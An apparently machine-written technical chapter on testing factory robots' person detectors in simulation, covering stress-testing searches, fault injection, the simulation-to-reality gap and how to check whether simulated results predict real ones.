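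If a transporter rounds a corner at 1.5 metres a second and a worker is crouching three metres ahead, it stops 1.125 metres short of him with the first detector and hits him with the second. The first detector's misses would matter little on this vehicle, because it detects the same people once they are closer, while the vehicle still has plenty of room to stop.

Recall for people crouching within four metres would reveal the problem, because it is 1 for the first detector and 0 for the second. A useful pass criterion therefore sets a minimum recall for each combination of posture and distance band that matters to the hazard, at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use, so that a good score in one combination can't offset a bad score in another. Splitting the results this way leaves fewer images in each combination, so the test needs more images to support a firm conclusion about any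 of them.

### Searching for failures

Factor tables work well for still images but poorly for people who move and make mistakes. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) give a small example in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*. A worker carries parts from a storage table to a robot, and a driverless vehicle takes the finished parts away. The worker has four possible actions (walk to the other station, pick up a part, wait, put it down) and performs six in a row, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Walking speed and the two coordinates of where the part lands can also vary. With only five values for each of these three, there are 512,000 behaviours.

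They reduce this number in two ways before they simulate anything. First, they use a simple model of the workflow to reject impossible sequences, such as putting down a part the worker has not picked up. They then rank the remaining sequences by how many basic errors separate them from the correct one, where an error means adding, omitting, replacing or swapping an action. Forgetting to wait for the vehicle, for example, counts as one error. They assume here that people make one mistake more often than four, which seems reasonable for trained staff but less so for a visitor.

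An algorithm can then search the remaining behaviours for dangerous ones. In 2020, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger did this with adaptive stress testing, which engineers had already applied to aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. The algorithm controls a virtual worker and searches for actions that make him collide with the robot. It picks an action, the simulator runs it for 0.2 seconds, and the algorithm receives a reward that grows as the robot moves faster and the worker gets closer to it. After eight actions, or earlier if there is a collision, the simulator returns to the start. The algorithm stores the sequences in a branching tree and returns more often to branches with high rewards, while still trying others. With 30 possible actions at each step, there are about 656 billion sequences of eight, and each search could try only 200.

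The test cell had fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain (an invisible barrier of light beams). The researchers planted one design fault at a time and ran each search ten times. For comparison, they used a search that picked every action at random.

| Planted fault | Random search | Tree search, version 1 | Tree search, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner's field too narrow | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
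| Robot's elbow reaches into the maintenance bay | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Part of the fence missing | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The guided search was clearly better, but the task was fairly easy. An episode lasts only 1.6 seconds, so the worker has to start near the fault to reach it, and the researchers chose the starting points. They argue that a real user would choose sensible ones too. That is fair when the user suspects where a fault might be, but choosing starting points this way makes the method less likely to find a fault where nobody thought to look.

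In Huck's thesis, a later comparison of six cells with 320 sequences per search showed a smaller advantage for the guided search. The random search missed the planted hazard in 7 of 60 attempts and the guided search in 1 of 60. The guided search's one miss was in the cell with the safety mat. It found the gentle contact on the right, kept returning to it and never found the left side, where the robot strikes hard enough to exceed the limit.

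The thesis also describes a search for dangerous situations involving a mobile robot in a factory where ceiling cameras track the workers, much as at Volvo. The virtual worker learned to let the robot pass and then step into a gap between the areas covered by its front and rear laser scanners. With one version of the reward, however, it learned to cause repeated near-collisions, because a collision would have ended the run and near-collisions gave a higher total reward. Rewarding only the single most dangerous moment almost eliminated this behaviour.

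In these simulations the robot's controller received the worker's true position, so the search could find weaknesses in the steering and the scanners but not in the recognition of people. To test a detector this way, the algorithm would also have to control the light and the worker's clothing and posture, and render an image at every step. It would be better to reward the algorithm only for misses within the stopping distance. If every missed frame counted, it might settle on scenarios in which the detector misses a worker at the far end of the hall for a long time without any danger.

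In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace the hand-written list of actions with the output of a vision language model, which processes both images and text. They give the model the robot's functional and safety requirements and have it generate human behaviour that violates them. They developed the method with PAL Robotics, a Spanish maker of robots for warehouses, shops and offices. The generated scenes made the robots' behaviour more variable than a baseline did, which helps to reveal situations in which a robot reacts unpredictably. Greater variability does not necessarily mean that the tests found more hazards, however, and the model may miss the same odd behaviour that a human safety engineer would.

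### Why these failures do not give a failure rate

When a search algorithm chooses the test scenarios, the share of runs that fail is not an estimate of how often the detector will fail in the factory. Suppose a worker crouches with the light behind him in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the detector misses him half the time but never misses anyone else. The real failure rate is one in 20,000. A search algorithm that finds this weak spot might use 90 of its next 100 runs to test it and record 45 failures. That 45 percent depends on which scenarios the algorithm chose, and a better algorithm would produce a higher figure for the same detector.

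The robot-cell experiments show the same effect. With the narrow scanner field, the random search took 167 episodes on average to find the collision (counting each unsuccessful search as 200), while the two tree searches took 70 and 50 in the same cell. Even the random search cannot be used to estimate an accident rate, because it picks all actions equally often. Four of the five walking actions are turns, so its virtual worker, unlike a real one, spends most of his time turning on the spot.

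To get a rate, an engineer has to know how often each situation occurs in the plant. Huck leaves probability out of his risk measure because models of how likely people are to behave in a certain way need a lot of data, and each is valid only for the task it was built on. Adaptive stress testing originally rewarded likely actions, but Huck and his colleagues removed that part because they wanted to find even improbable hazards. A pairwise test doesn't give a rate either, since it gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones.

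An engineer can still replay the sequence that led to a failure, repair the fault and keep the scene as a permanent test for later versions. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because Huck and colleagues point out that the method can only produce counterexamples and cannot guarantee safety.

Huck later combined the search for hazards with a form of exhaustive testing. A program first explores a model of the worker, the robot and the safety rules that is simple enough to search completely, and picks out every sequence of events that might be dangerous. The detailed simulator then runs only those sequences. In his experiments, this two-level method outperformed the guided search overall, though the guided search did better in some cases. The search is complete only for the simplified model, so it would not cover all of a detector's errors, which depend on image details that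 such a model leaves out.

### Injecting faults

All the tests so far simulate working equipment. In fault injection, the engineer adds a fault to the simulation, reruns a scene that the system has already passed and checks whether it still passes. For a camera system, the faults might include a frozen picture, lost frames, a late message, a dirty lens or a camera knocked out of position.

A frozen picture is dangerous because the detector keeps reporting an empty aisle with full confidence. The usual protection is a timer that stops the transporter if no new picture arrives. With a half-second limit, the transporter travels 0.75 metres before it brakes, the same distance it covers while gathering and processing three frames, so the stopping distance remains 1.875 metres. A one-second limit increases it to 2.625 metres. The test should freeze the picture just before the person comes into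 view, since the engineer would learn little from a freeze in an empty hall.

Lost frames can expose a fault that testing the detector alone would miss. Suppose the vehicle stops only after three consecutive detections, the network drops every third frame, and the software restarts its count after each gap. The count never reaches three, so the vehicle never stops, even if the detector finds the person in every frame that arrives.

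VALU3S, a research project on testing methods, injected faults into a simulated cell in which people and robots assemble transformers. It connected FERAL, a simulation framework from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, to the factory simulator CIROS. FERAL can corrupt the messages between components or alter the robot model. The project's account describes no camera faults, but message faults would be a suitable way to simulate the lost and delayed frames described above. Simulating a dirty lens would require changing the rendered image.

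Faults also multiply the number of tests. If each of ten faults can begin at ten different moments, 16 scenes require 1,600 tests, so the designer has to sample or search here as well.

### The tests for Hitachi

Two projects by the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) for the Japanese company Hitachi combine several of these techniques. The earlier one concerned automated forklifts at blind corners, where a forklift has to slow down because it and a worker on foot can't see each other in time. Sensors mounted in the building can detect when nobody is near and signal the forklift to cross faster, but the forklift then depends on a wireless link that can fail. In *Safe Interaction of Automated Forklifts and Humans at Blind Corners*, Drabek, Kosmalska and colleagues (2021) designed the system so that the forklift drives more slowly when the link fails or suffers interference, and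 checked the design in a simulated warehouse.

Fraunhofer IKS's *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently* describes scenes built in Webots, an open-source robot simulator. The researchers isolated one corner so that route planning and other traffic would not affect the result. They varied the worker's distance from the corner, so that in some runs he crossed ahead of a fast forklift and in others behind a slow one. The virtual workers could give way or ignore the forklift, and a control program ran the variations in batches. Forklifts that could use the sensors crossed in about 30 percent less time on average, and there were no collisions.

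The time saving is useful to know, but the absence of collisions is harder to interpret because neither this article nor Fraunhofer IKS's *Infrastructure sensors for safe, automated forklifts* gives the number of runs. Webots also provides cameras that emulate object recognition by having the simulator list the objects in view. A test with such a camera can show whether the forklift reacts correctly to a detection, but not whether a learned detector would have found the worker behind the shelves.

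The researchers then simulated traffic across the whole warehouse, where monitoring software flagged critical situations for a person to inspect. This revealed hazards the team had not expected, and Fraunhofer IKS suggests that finding them may matter more than the measured benefit at the corner. Finding such hazards required a broad set of scenes, unlike measuring the effect of the sensors, which required a narrow set in which little else changed.

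The later project tested a robot arm that moves a workpiece to a target while a worker enters its space in various ways. The arm's motion planner learned by trial and error, which does not guarantee safe output, so Fraunhofer IKS surrounded it with protective checks that can intervene. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* reports results from 10,000 Webots scenarios as a safety rate, the share of scenarios completed safely, and a success rate, the share in which the arm finished its task. Both are necessary because an arm that never moves would presumably have a perfect safety rate and a success rate of zero.

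Each protective check raised the safety rate, and all of them together raised it more than any one alone, which suggests that they catch different errors. The checks also lowered the success rate because they sometimes stopped the arm when the planner would have finished safely without them. The institute calls the loss of productivity acceptable. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), apparently the research paper on the same work, also concludes that the checks are effective.

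The institute does not give the rates of safe runs in its account of the 10,000 scenarios. Its description would fit an improvement from 90 to 99 percent, which would still leave 100 unsafe runs in 10,000, or one from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, which would leave only one.

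## How simulated and real factories differ

A safety rate from 10,000 Webots scenarios measures how safely a robot arm operates in simulation. The real plant has somewhat different light, cameras, clutter and people, so the system may perform worse there. Engineers call these differences, and the change in performance they cause, the reality gap.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, describes the gap between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps, each with its own physical cause, and calls the idea of a single gap a common misconception. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that different gaps need different remedies, so an engineer has to identify the gap before changing anything. For a factory detector, it is useful to separate differences in appearance, sensor, content and behaviour.

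### Appearance, sensor, content and behaviour

The appearance gap concerns textures, reflections and light. Shiny objects are especially hard to simulate because they reflect their surroundings. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on rendered images of 32 small machine parts and tested them on photographs. A detector trained on parts with carefully chosen materials missed far more of the small steel balls than one trained on parts with random materials. The researchers think the first detector had learned highlights that exist only in the renderer. The film around a wrapped pallet poses a similar problem on a factory floor. Better rendering can close much of this gap if someone measures the real materials and lamps.

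The sensor gap arises inside the camera and as the image travels to the computer. For example, when a loading bay door opens on a sunny morning, the image from a camera above the bay can turn white for a second until the exposure adjusts. A worker who walks in during that second is invisible. Reproducing this requires a model of the camera's exposure control, and making the simulated bay look more realistic would not help. Simulating noise, blur and compression also requires a camera model, while simulating dirt requires measurements of how quickly the lens gets dirty in that spot. *Fail2Progress* (2025), a study of robots that learn from their failures, also lists delays in the real robot, which changes to the image cannot reproduce.

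The content gap is everything in the real factory that nobody modelled. A better renderer does not help, because it can only draw what is in the scene. The virtual parts in the machine-part study came from design files, so they lacked the scratches, rust and casting marks of the real ones. In a factory hall, the simulation might lack a ladder against a rack, or a jacket hanging from a trolley at shoulder height, which a detector could mistake for a person. The review *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes the same difficulty in quality inspection, where developers have many images of good parts but few of bad ones, and production eventually creates defects that nobody anticipated.

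The behaviour gap is the difference between how simulated and real people act. Unlike the virtual workers at Chalmers, real ones crouch to pick up a dropped screw or carry boxes that hide them from the waist up. They also adapt to the robot, and some will probably step out closer in front of a transporter once they learn that it always stops. More realistic rendering cannot close this gap. Developers can watch how staff crouch and carry things, but they cannot observe how staff react to a robot until it arrives.

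*Physical AI* points out that a closed loop amplifies every kind of gap, because an early mistake takes the robot into situations that its training did not cover. For example, a robot that detects a worker late is already so close that his head may be outside the next picture, which makes him harder to recognise.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization lets a developer train a detector without an exact simulated copy of the plant. The developer randomly varies textures, lights, poses and backgrounds over thousands of images, so the detector cannot rely on the look of one simulation. If the variation is wide enough, the real plant should look to the detector like another variant.

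For example, SynthRender, the open-source program used in the machine-part study, starts each image by picking a panoramic photograph as the surroundings and a material for the table. It then places the camera, sets the brightness and colour of three lamps, and chooses which parts to show. It tries up to 1,000 positions for each part and leaves the part out if none fits. Finally, a physics engine simulates the parts falling onto the table and settling.

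The total brightness of the lamps follows a formula:

```
    E(f) = E_max · (f / (N − 1))^γ        f = 0, 1, ..., N − 1
```

Here N is the number of scenes, f is the scene's position in the sequence and E_max is the highest permitted brightness. With γ = 1, brightness rises evenly from the first scene to the last. With γ = 2, half the scenes get less than a quarter of the maximum. The higher γ produces fewer overexposed images, which a real camera with well-chosen settings would rarely take.

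Too much randomness in simulated scenes can be harmful. In *SORDI.ai*, Abou Akar, Tekli and colleagues describe a BMW dataset with more than a million rendered images, 111 object classes and 20 industrial scenes. They warn that unrestricted randomization could make a large hall so chaotic that a detector could no longer learn that boxes usually stand on pallets. Their program therefore mostly moves objects along the floor and turns them about a vertical axis, so that nothing floats. The first of its three levels of variation changes only the objects. The second also changes the walls, floor and ceiling, using 320 materials, and the third also changes the lamps.

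Araya-Martinez and colleagues measured which kinds of variation matter by adding features one after another, then removing them one at a time from the best configuration. Letting the parts fall under gravity made the biggest difference, both when added and when removed. Several of the 32 classes differ only in size, and parts lying on a table at a realistic distance from the camera give the detector reliable clues to their size. Coloured lamps and the real camera's focal length and image centre brought smaller gains, while uneven brightness added little. Random materials on the parts raised the mAP on photographs from 92.5 to 95.1 percent.

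However, the virtual camera always pointed at the parts, so the detector was not trained on images from a misaligned camera. Misalignment may matter more in a plant than on a laboratory table.

### Reconstruction from real parts

Developers can also make digital copies of real parts from photographs, which is useful when they have no design files. Araya-Martinez and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. One was 3D Gaussian splatting, the method used to copy Volvo's factory hall. Another was TRELLIS, a generative model that infers a part's shape and surface from one or a few pictures.

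| Shape of the part | Surface of the part | mAP on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Design file | Random materials | 95.1 |
| Scan by Gaussian splatting | Random materials | 92.8 |
| Design file | Materials chosen by hand | 92.5 |
| Generated by TRELLIS | Generated by TRELLIS | 86.8 |
| Scan by Gaussian splatting | As scanned | 86.6 |
| Design file | Generated from one photograph | 85.9 |

The detector trained on surfaces scanned from photographs of the real parts was one of the weakest. A scan also records the shadows and lighting of the room where the photographs were taken, and the detector learns those along with the part. Replacing the scanned surfaces with random materials while keeping the same shapes raised the score by 6.2 points.

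A realistic background made no clear difference to the score, which was 92.1 percent with a scan of the test room behind the parts and 92.5 percent with random backgrounds. This may not hold for recognising workers in a crowded hall, because racks and pallets can hide part of a person, whereas the machine parts lay mostly near the centre of the image, on a table or in a box.

### Detectors trained in simulation

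Three other studies trained detectors on simulated images and tested them on real photographs. In *Monitoring manufacturing systems using AI* (2024), Urgo, Terkaj and Simonetti used a virtual copy of a pilot plant in Milan that repairs and recycles circuit boards. Their detector had to find the boards and the pallets that carry them. In *Virtual Commissioning of AI Vision Systems for Human-Robot Collaboration Using Digital Twins* (2025), Khan, Khan and Malik modelled a cell that a person shares with a robot arm. Virtual commissioning means testing a system's design and control before building it. In *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026), Hutter-Mironovova of the robot maker Yaskawa used NVIDIA's Isaac Sim to train a detector for seven kinds of fruit.

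The table gives each detector's mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The last column shows the score after the researchers added real images to the training data.

| Study | Real test images | Simulated test | Real test | Real test after adding real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Araya-Martinez and colleagues | 508, machine parts | 99.3 | 95.1 | 98.8 (10 images) |
| Urgo and colleagues | 200, pallets and circuit boards | 99.1 | 54.5 | 90.0 (about 470 images) |
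| Hutter-Mironovova | 100, plastic fruit | not reported | 62.6 | 97.4 (50 images) |
| Khan and colleagues | about 120, a person and a robot | 97.4 | 25.4 | 70.9 (424 images from elsewhere) |

The tasks and models differ too much to rank the methods. But the number of simulated images does not explain the results, because the Milan group trained on more than 25,000 and the machine-part group on only 3,200. When the fruit study used 5,000 simulated images instead of 1,000, the score on plastic fruit rose from 62.6 to 65.6 percent, but the score on real fruit fell from 56.5 to 51.0 percent. The study reports only one score for each setting, so differences this small could be due to chance.

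Adding a few real images helped much more. In the machine-part study, adding one real image raised the score from 95.1 to 97.1 percent. However, one image in this dataset can show 64 parts, so even ten images may contain several hundred labelled objects. The added images presumably also came from the same camera as the test images, in which case the gain would be smaller in another plant.

Of these four experiments, only the one by Khan and colleagues included people. It used a crude virtual worker and 211 frames from three short simulated videos. The detector found 99.5 percent of the people in simulated images but only 39.8 percent in photographs of the real cell, where about three in four of the boxes it labeled "human" were wrong. Adding 300 general photographs of people and 124 of the robot raised recall for people to 61.2 percent, so the detector still missed almost four in ten.

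The near-perfect score in simulation is also somewhat suspect. The group took neighbouring frames from the same videos, made altered copies of them and only then divided the images into training and test sets, so many test images were probably near-copies of training images. The network could also already recognise people before the group retrained it. The paper gives no score from that stage, so it is unclear whether the simulated images helped or made the network worse.

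In Milan, the detector did well when an object lay in the middle of the picture against a plain background, and poorly in complex scenes with several objects. An average over all the photographs therefore obscures the poor results in complex scenes, which would matter most in a working plant. Part of the drop may also come from the labels. Hand-drawn boxes and the software's boxes for the same objects had an average IoU of 0.94 for pallets but only 0.84 for the small circuit boards. Errors of this size hardly affect a test that accepts an IoU of 0.5, but they lower the score in a stricter one.

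Tests in a laboratory mock-up can also mislead a developer, in much the same way as rendered images. Using only real photographs, 50 of them for training, the fruit detector scored 97.8 percent on plastic fruit against a familiar background and 74.8 percent on real fruit against a new one. Adding 1,000 simulated images to the training left the score on real fruit practically unchanged at 74.7 percent.

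Some published scores do not measure transfer to real images. Shih and colleagues report a perfect mAP, but they tested on scenes pasted together from the same stock of cut-outs as the training scenes, so the same photograph of a wrench could appear in both. They checked results on pictures from the robot's own camera only by eye and did not score them. For BMW's dataset, Abou Akar and colleagues did evaluate their detectors on real images, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because, as Araya-Martinez and colleagues note, BMW has not publicly released the real test set.

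### Training a detector and testing one

The experiments in the table show that simulated images can help train a detector, especially when combined with some real ones. They do not show that a simulated test can measure how well a detector works, because the researchers used photographs for that. The 95.1 percent from the machine-part study therefore does not show that simulation is realistic enough for safety tests.

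The studies suggest that simulated tests are a poor guide to performance on photographs. In the machine-part study, detectors trained with random materials and with hand-chosen materials both scored 99.3 percent on simulated images. On photographs, the detector trained with random materials scored 95.1 percent and the other scored 92.5 percent. A developer with only the simulated scores would have had no reason to prefer the better detector. A stricter measure, which averages over IoU thresholds up to 0.95, ranked the two correctly in simulation. But both scored above 96 percent on that measure in simulation, compared with about 80 to 83 percent on photographs.

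The simulated test images were made with the same program and settings as the training images, so the test mainly measured how well each detector had learned the simulation it was trained on. The result might differ for a detector trained on real photographs, or for a test built in another simulator.

Training benefits from variety, even if much of it is unrealistic, whereas a test should show the objects in the plant about as often as they occur there. Random materials produced the best detector in the machine-part study, but a test that used them would include parts not found in any plant. The scanned surfaces were worse for training but might be better for testing, which the study did not examine.

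Training in simulation can transfer well to a real factory even when testing in simulation misleads. Suppose a plant wraps its pallets in clear film, and one in five workers who cross the robot's path is partly behind the film. The simulated hall has no film. The developer trains one detector on images full of random shapes, some of them half-transparent, and another on unaltered images of the simulated hall. In the simulated test, each detector finds 990 of 1,000 workers.

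In the plant, 1,000 workers cross the robot's path, 800 in clear view and 200 behind film. Both detectors find 792 of the 800. The first also finds 160 of the 200 behind film, because it learned to recognise partly covered people from training with random shapes, while the second finds none of them. Recall is therefore 95.2 percent for the first detector and 79.2 percent for the second. Simulated training worked well for the first detector, but the simulated test could not show that the second was worse.

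Suppose a simulator draws people as plain grey mannequins, and a detector trained on these images finds only 40 percent of real workers. The developer therefore trains another detector on photographs and uses the simulator only to test it.

| Posture | Recall in the simulator | Recall in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Crouching | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Lying | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Every recall figure from the simulator is too low, but the tests correctly reveal that the system is weak at recognizing people lying down. The training photographs contained hardly any such people, and a grey mannequin has the right outline to expose this gap. Collecting photographs of people on the floor is the right response. This simulator is useless for training but helpful for testing, though its figures cannot be used as estimates of recall in the plant. Finding out which case applies to a real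 simulator requires staging the same scenes in the simulator and in the plant and comparing the results.

### What nobody modelled

A test cannot reveal how a detector responds to something that never appears in it. Let p be the share of real encounters that involve unmodelled content, such as the film. The detector misses a share m_in of people in the modelled situations and a share m_out in the others. Its real miss rate is then:

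```
    m = (1 − p) · m_in + p · m_out
```

If p is 2 percent, m_in is 0.1 percent and m_out is 50 percent, the real miss rate is about 1.1 percent. The simulator samples only the modelled situations, so its estimate settles at 0.1 percent, about one-eleventh of the real rate. Increasing the number of runs from 10,000 to ten million makes the estimate more precise but brings it no closer to the real rate. A search algorithm has the same limitation, because it can combine only the objects and actions that somebody has given it. Domain randomization may cover a missing object by luck, as it did with the film, but nobody can tell from the simulation whether it has.

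Some engineers worry little about the reality gap, the difference between simulation and the real world. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers evaluated Surrealist, a program that searches for simulated scenes in which a mobile robot fails. Their average answer about the reality gap was 4.5 on a scale where 5 meant no concern at all. Surrealist had produced every failure that one of the engineers had seen.

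That is encouraging for navigation, where a robot mainly needs to know that something solid is in the way. It is weaker evidence for recognition, which depends much more on what the object looks like. The comment also covers only failures the engineer had already seen. The engineers did raise concerns about noise in the robot's perception, moving elements and overly simple shapes. Real industrial obstacles are seldom as regular as the cubes and cylinders in the tests.

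Information about what the simulator lacks therefore has to come from the plant. The cheapest way to get it is a floor survey, in which somebody walks through every area with a list of the simulator's objects, materials and postures and writes down anything not on it. The survey should cover each shift, because cleaners and night staff bring different equipment and work in different light. Somebody doing the survey in March would notice the film in the first aisle but miss the extra pallets that fill the aisles before Christmas.

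Incident records, such as reports of accidents and near misses, repair logs and lists of emergency stops, go back further than a survey and include rare events that a surveyor would be unlikely to witness. They also describe work outside normal production. A simulation of everyday work would probably leave out the kind of inspection during which the man in Goseong died. But the records include only what somebody noticed and reported, and those from before the robot arrived don't show how people behave around it.

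Logged images from the plant's own cameras capture the light, dirt, compression and clutter together. The developer should save them at random times. If the software saves only images in which the detector found somebody, the log will leave out many of the people the detector missed. Rare objects require large samples. If an object appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 63 percent chance of including it.

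Logging images also has drawbacks. Abou Akar and colleagues list privacy and security among the obstacles to taking pictures in industrial plants, and someone has to label the images. In the Milan study, three people needed 515 minutes to label 722 images, a rate of about 12 hours per 1,000.

Once a missing object is found, somebody has to model it, estimate how often it occurs and rerun the tests. Adding logged images to the training set may fix the detector, but the simulated test will still lack the object. The logs also roughly indicate how much is still missing. If every new batch of images contains objects that the simulator lacks, it is far from complete. If several batches in a row add nothing new, the remaining omissions are probably rare, at least in the places and seasons that the cameras have covered.

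## Whether a simulated result predicts a real one

Plant logs can show which objects a simulator lacks, but not how often its test results are wrong. A ladder missing from the simulator may never affect the detector, while a small error in the simulated camera may affect every run. Anyone who relies on simulated tests needs to know their predictive validity, which is how well a pass or failure in simulation predicts the result in the same real situation.

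Predictive validity is different from visual realism. The simulator with the grey mannequins looked unrealistic but still exposed the detector's weakness with people lying down. A test in a photorealistic aisle can pass a detector that would fail in the real factory if the simulation returns detections instantly and the real detector needs 200 milliseconds per image.

A test of BMW's camera software for car interiors provides some evidence that simulated results can predict real ones even when the images differ. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes how researchers rendered scenes of a driver and a cabin, then staged 53 of them in a real car. The software gave equally right or equally wrong answers on the rendered and real images 89 percent of the time. But the images themselves were not very alike. The renders scored 159.5 on a standard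 measure of the distance between two sets of images, where lower is closer. Repainting the renders in the style of a real photograph reduced the score only to 151.9 and raised the agreement by 2.6 percent.

A simulator is valid only for a particular detector, range of scenes and pass criterion. The University of York's *Using simulation*, a guide to safety assurance, similarly states that how closely a simulation must match reality depends on what it models and why.

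### Staging every scene twice

Engineers measure predictive validity by staging the same scenarios in simulation and on the factory floor, running the same detector in both, and comparing the two outcomes for each scenario. For a driverless transporter, each scenario would specify the worker's position, posture and clothing, the lighting, and the vehicle's speed and route.

The engineers should draw the scenarios at random from the operating domain. If they repeat only the simulated failures on the factory floor, they cannot find false passes, which are scenarios the detector passes in simulation but fails in reality. The detector's weights, its confidence threshold and the pass criterion have to be the same in simulation and on the floor.

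Positions in the real and simulated scenes have to match too. Tape on the floor may be enough to mark where a worker stands, but a moving vehicle needs tracking. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tracked a model car and its obstacles with four infrared cameras and reflective markers. When they checked the system on two markers 240 millimetres apart, its average error was 0.4 millimetres. The BMW group asked three people who had not worked on the test software whether each of 53 real scenes matched its render, and they said all of them did.

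The team should record the simulated results before it runs tests on the factory floor. Otherwise, it may adjust the simulator to match real results it has already seen. Such adjustments can be useful, but the team then needs new pairs of simulated and real results to find out whether they helped.

Single runs can also mislead. Suppose the transporter fails a borderline scenario in one run out of ten, both in simulation and on the factory floor. Even with a perfect simulator, one simulated run and one real run would then disagree 18 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Repeating each scenario shows how much of the disagreement is chance. The BMW group gave every image to the software three times and took the majority answer.

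If a dummy replaces a person in a dangerous real scene, the simulated scene should contain a model of the dummy. Comparing the two scenes cannot show whether the detector treats the dummy like a person.

### An invented example with 200 pairs

Suppose a team has staged 200 scenarios in this way, with these invented results:

| | Fails on the floor | Passes on the floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
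| Fails in simulation | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Passes in simulation | 6 | 162 | 168 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Agreement between simulated and real results is a poor measure of a simulator when real failures are rare, as they should be by the time a team tests on the factory floor. The two agree in 176 of the 200 scenarios, or 88 percent, but a simulator that always predicted a pass would be right in 180, or 90 percent, without ever finding a fault.

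It is more useful to know that simulation revealed 14 of the 20 real failures (70 percent), and that 6 of the 168 scenarios that passed in simulation failed on the floor (3.6 percent). The 3.6 percent matters most when deciding whether to let the machine run among people, because these are the failures that remain after a clean simulated test. The 18 false alarms take up engineering time but hurt nobody, unless the team gets so used to them that it starts dismissing real alarms.

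However, the 3.6 percent applies only to a similar mix of scenarios. In a plant that is easier than the test, only 10 of 1,000 scenarios might fail in reality. If simulation still reveals 70 percent of real failures and still raises a false alarm in one in ten of the other scenarios, 894 scenarios pass in simulation and 3 of them, or 0.3 percent, fail on the factory floor. The percentage is lower even though the simulator is no better. The 70 percent will probably carry over better to a different mix, but it is estimated from only 20 real failures and may vary between kinds of scene. For example, simulated tests might reveal nearly every failure caused by a rack that hides a worker and hardly any caused by glare.

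Equal average scores are weak evidence that a simulated result predicts a real one. Suppose a model fails 20 of 200 scenarios in simulation and 20 of the same 200 on the factory floor, but no scenario fails in both. The pass rate is 90 percent in both places, yet the simulated tests reveal none of the real failures. Engineers who used them to decide what to repair would work on the wrong scenarios.

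### Comparisons with physical tests

No published factory study appears to contain such a table for a person detector. Khan and colleagues tested their detector on simulated and real images of a robot cell, but the two sets did not show the same scenes. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* reports that all eight engineers who evaluated Surrealist found the program effective or very effective at revealing unknown failures, but one would still repeat the tests on the real robot. Their opinions are informed, but a paired test could have checked them.

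The BMW experiment is the closest match for recognition, though it concerns car interiors. Simulated and real results agreed 89 percent of the time, but that figure counts twelve individual features, such as the seat belt or a suitcase, rather than whole scenes. If every feature counted in all 53 scenes, there were about 70 disagreements, or more than one per scene on average. Under the study's strictest criterion, one wrong feature made a scene fail, so agreement on whole scenes could be far lower than 89 percent. Results for the driver's phone, gender and emotion almost always matched, while disagreements were more common for luggage behind the front seats and a belt across a black shirt. Partly hidden objects and dark clothing on a dark background are common in factories too.

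Lambertenghi and colleagues compared four ways of testing a Donkey Car, the kind of model car described earlier. In the first, simulation, both the car and its sensor data were virtual. In the second, the real car drove but received rendered sensor data. In the third, mixed reality, the real car used its real sensors, and software blended virtual objects into their output. The fourth test was entirely real. The car ran either a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands or a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path.

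The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit something or left its lane.

| Software and scene | Real test | Simulation | Real car, rendered data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, same scene | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
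| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulation overestimated real performance in some cases and underestimated it in others, even though its floor used 48-megapixel photographs of the real one. To find the cause, the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles instead of its own measurements. It then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the failures came from perception. The simulated car steered and braked somewhat differently from the real one (its left turns were much too tight), but this did not determine whether it completed the runs.

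Mixed reality reproduced the pattern of failures, which makes it attractive for factories, where a real robot could drive through the real hall while software adds a virtual worker to its camera image. However, the numbers are small, and the runs repeated three layouts rather than covering many different scenarios. The worker would also still be rendered, even though the background is real, so a test of whether the detector recognises people would keep the part of the gap between simulation and reality that matters most.

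*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16 Donkey Car with its virtual copy on the same 11-metre track, while software degraded the camera image with noise, blur, fog and similar effects. Testing three networks with 19 effects at five strengths gave 285 pairs of simulated and physical runs. The overall failure rates were similar, at 69 percent in simulation and 72 percent on the physical track, but 25 of the 86 simulated passes that the researchers followed up (29 percent) failed on the real track.

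That figure is high partly because the degraded images made failure common everywhere. The researchers also departed from the ideal design by training separate networks for the virtual and the real car, so some of the disagreement may come from the networks rather than the simulator.

The researchers also rated how badly each run went. The severity was the same in 58 percent of the pairs, worse in reality in 27 percent and worse in simulation in 15 percent. When an attacker had manipulated the images to fool the network, however, 16 of the 36 pairs were worse in simulation and none was worse in reality. A single correction factor that assumed simulation was too easy would therefore have been wrong for the manipulated images.

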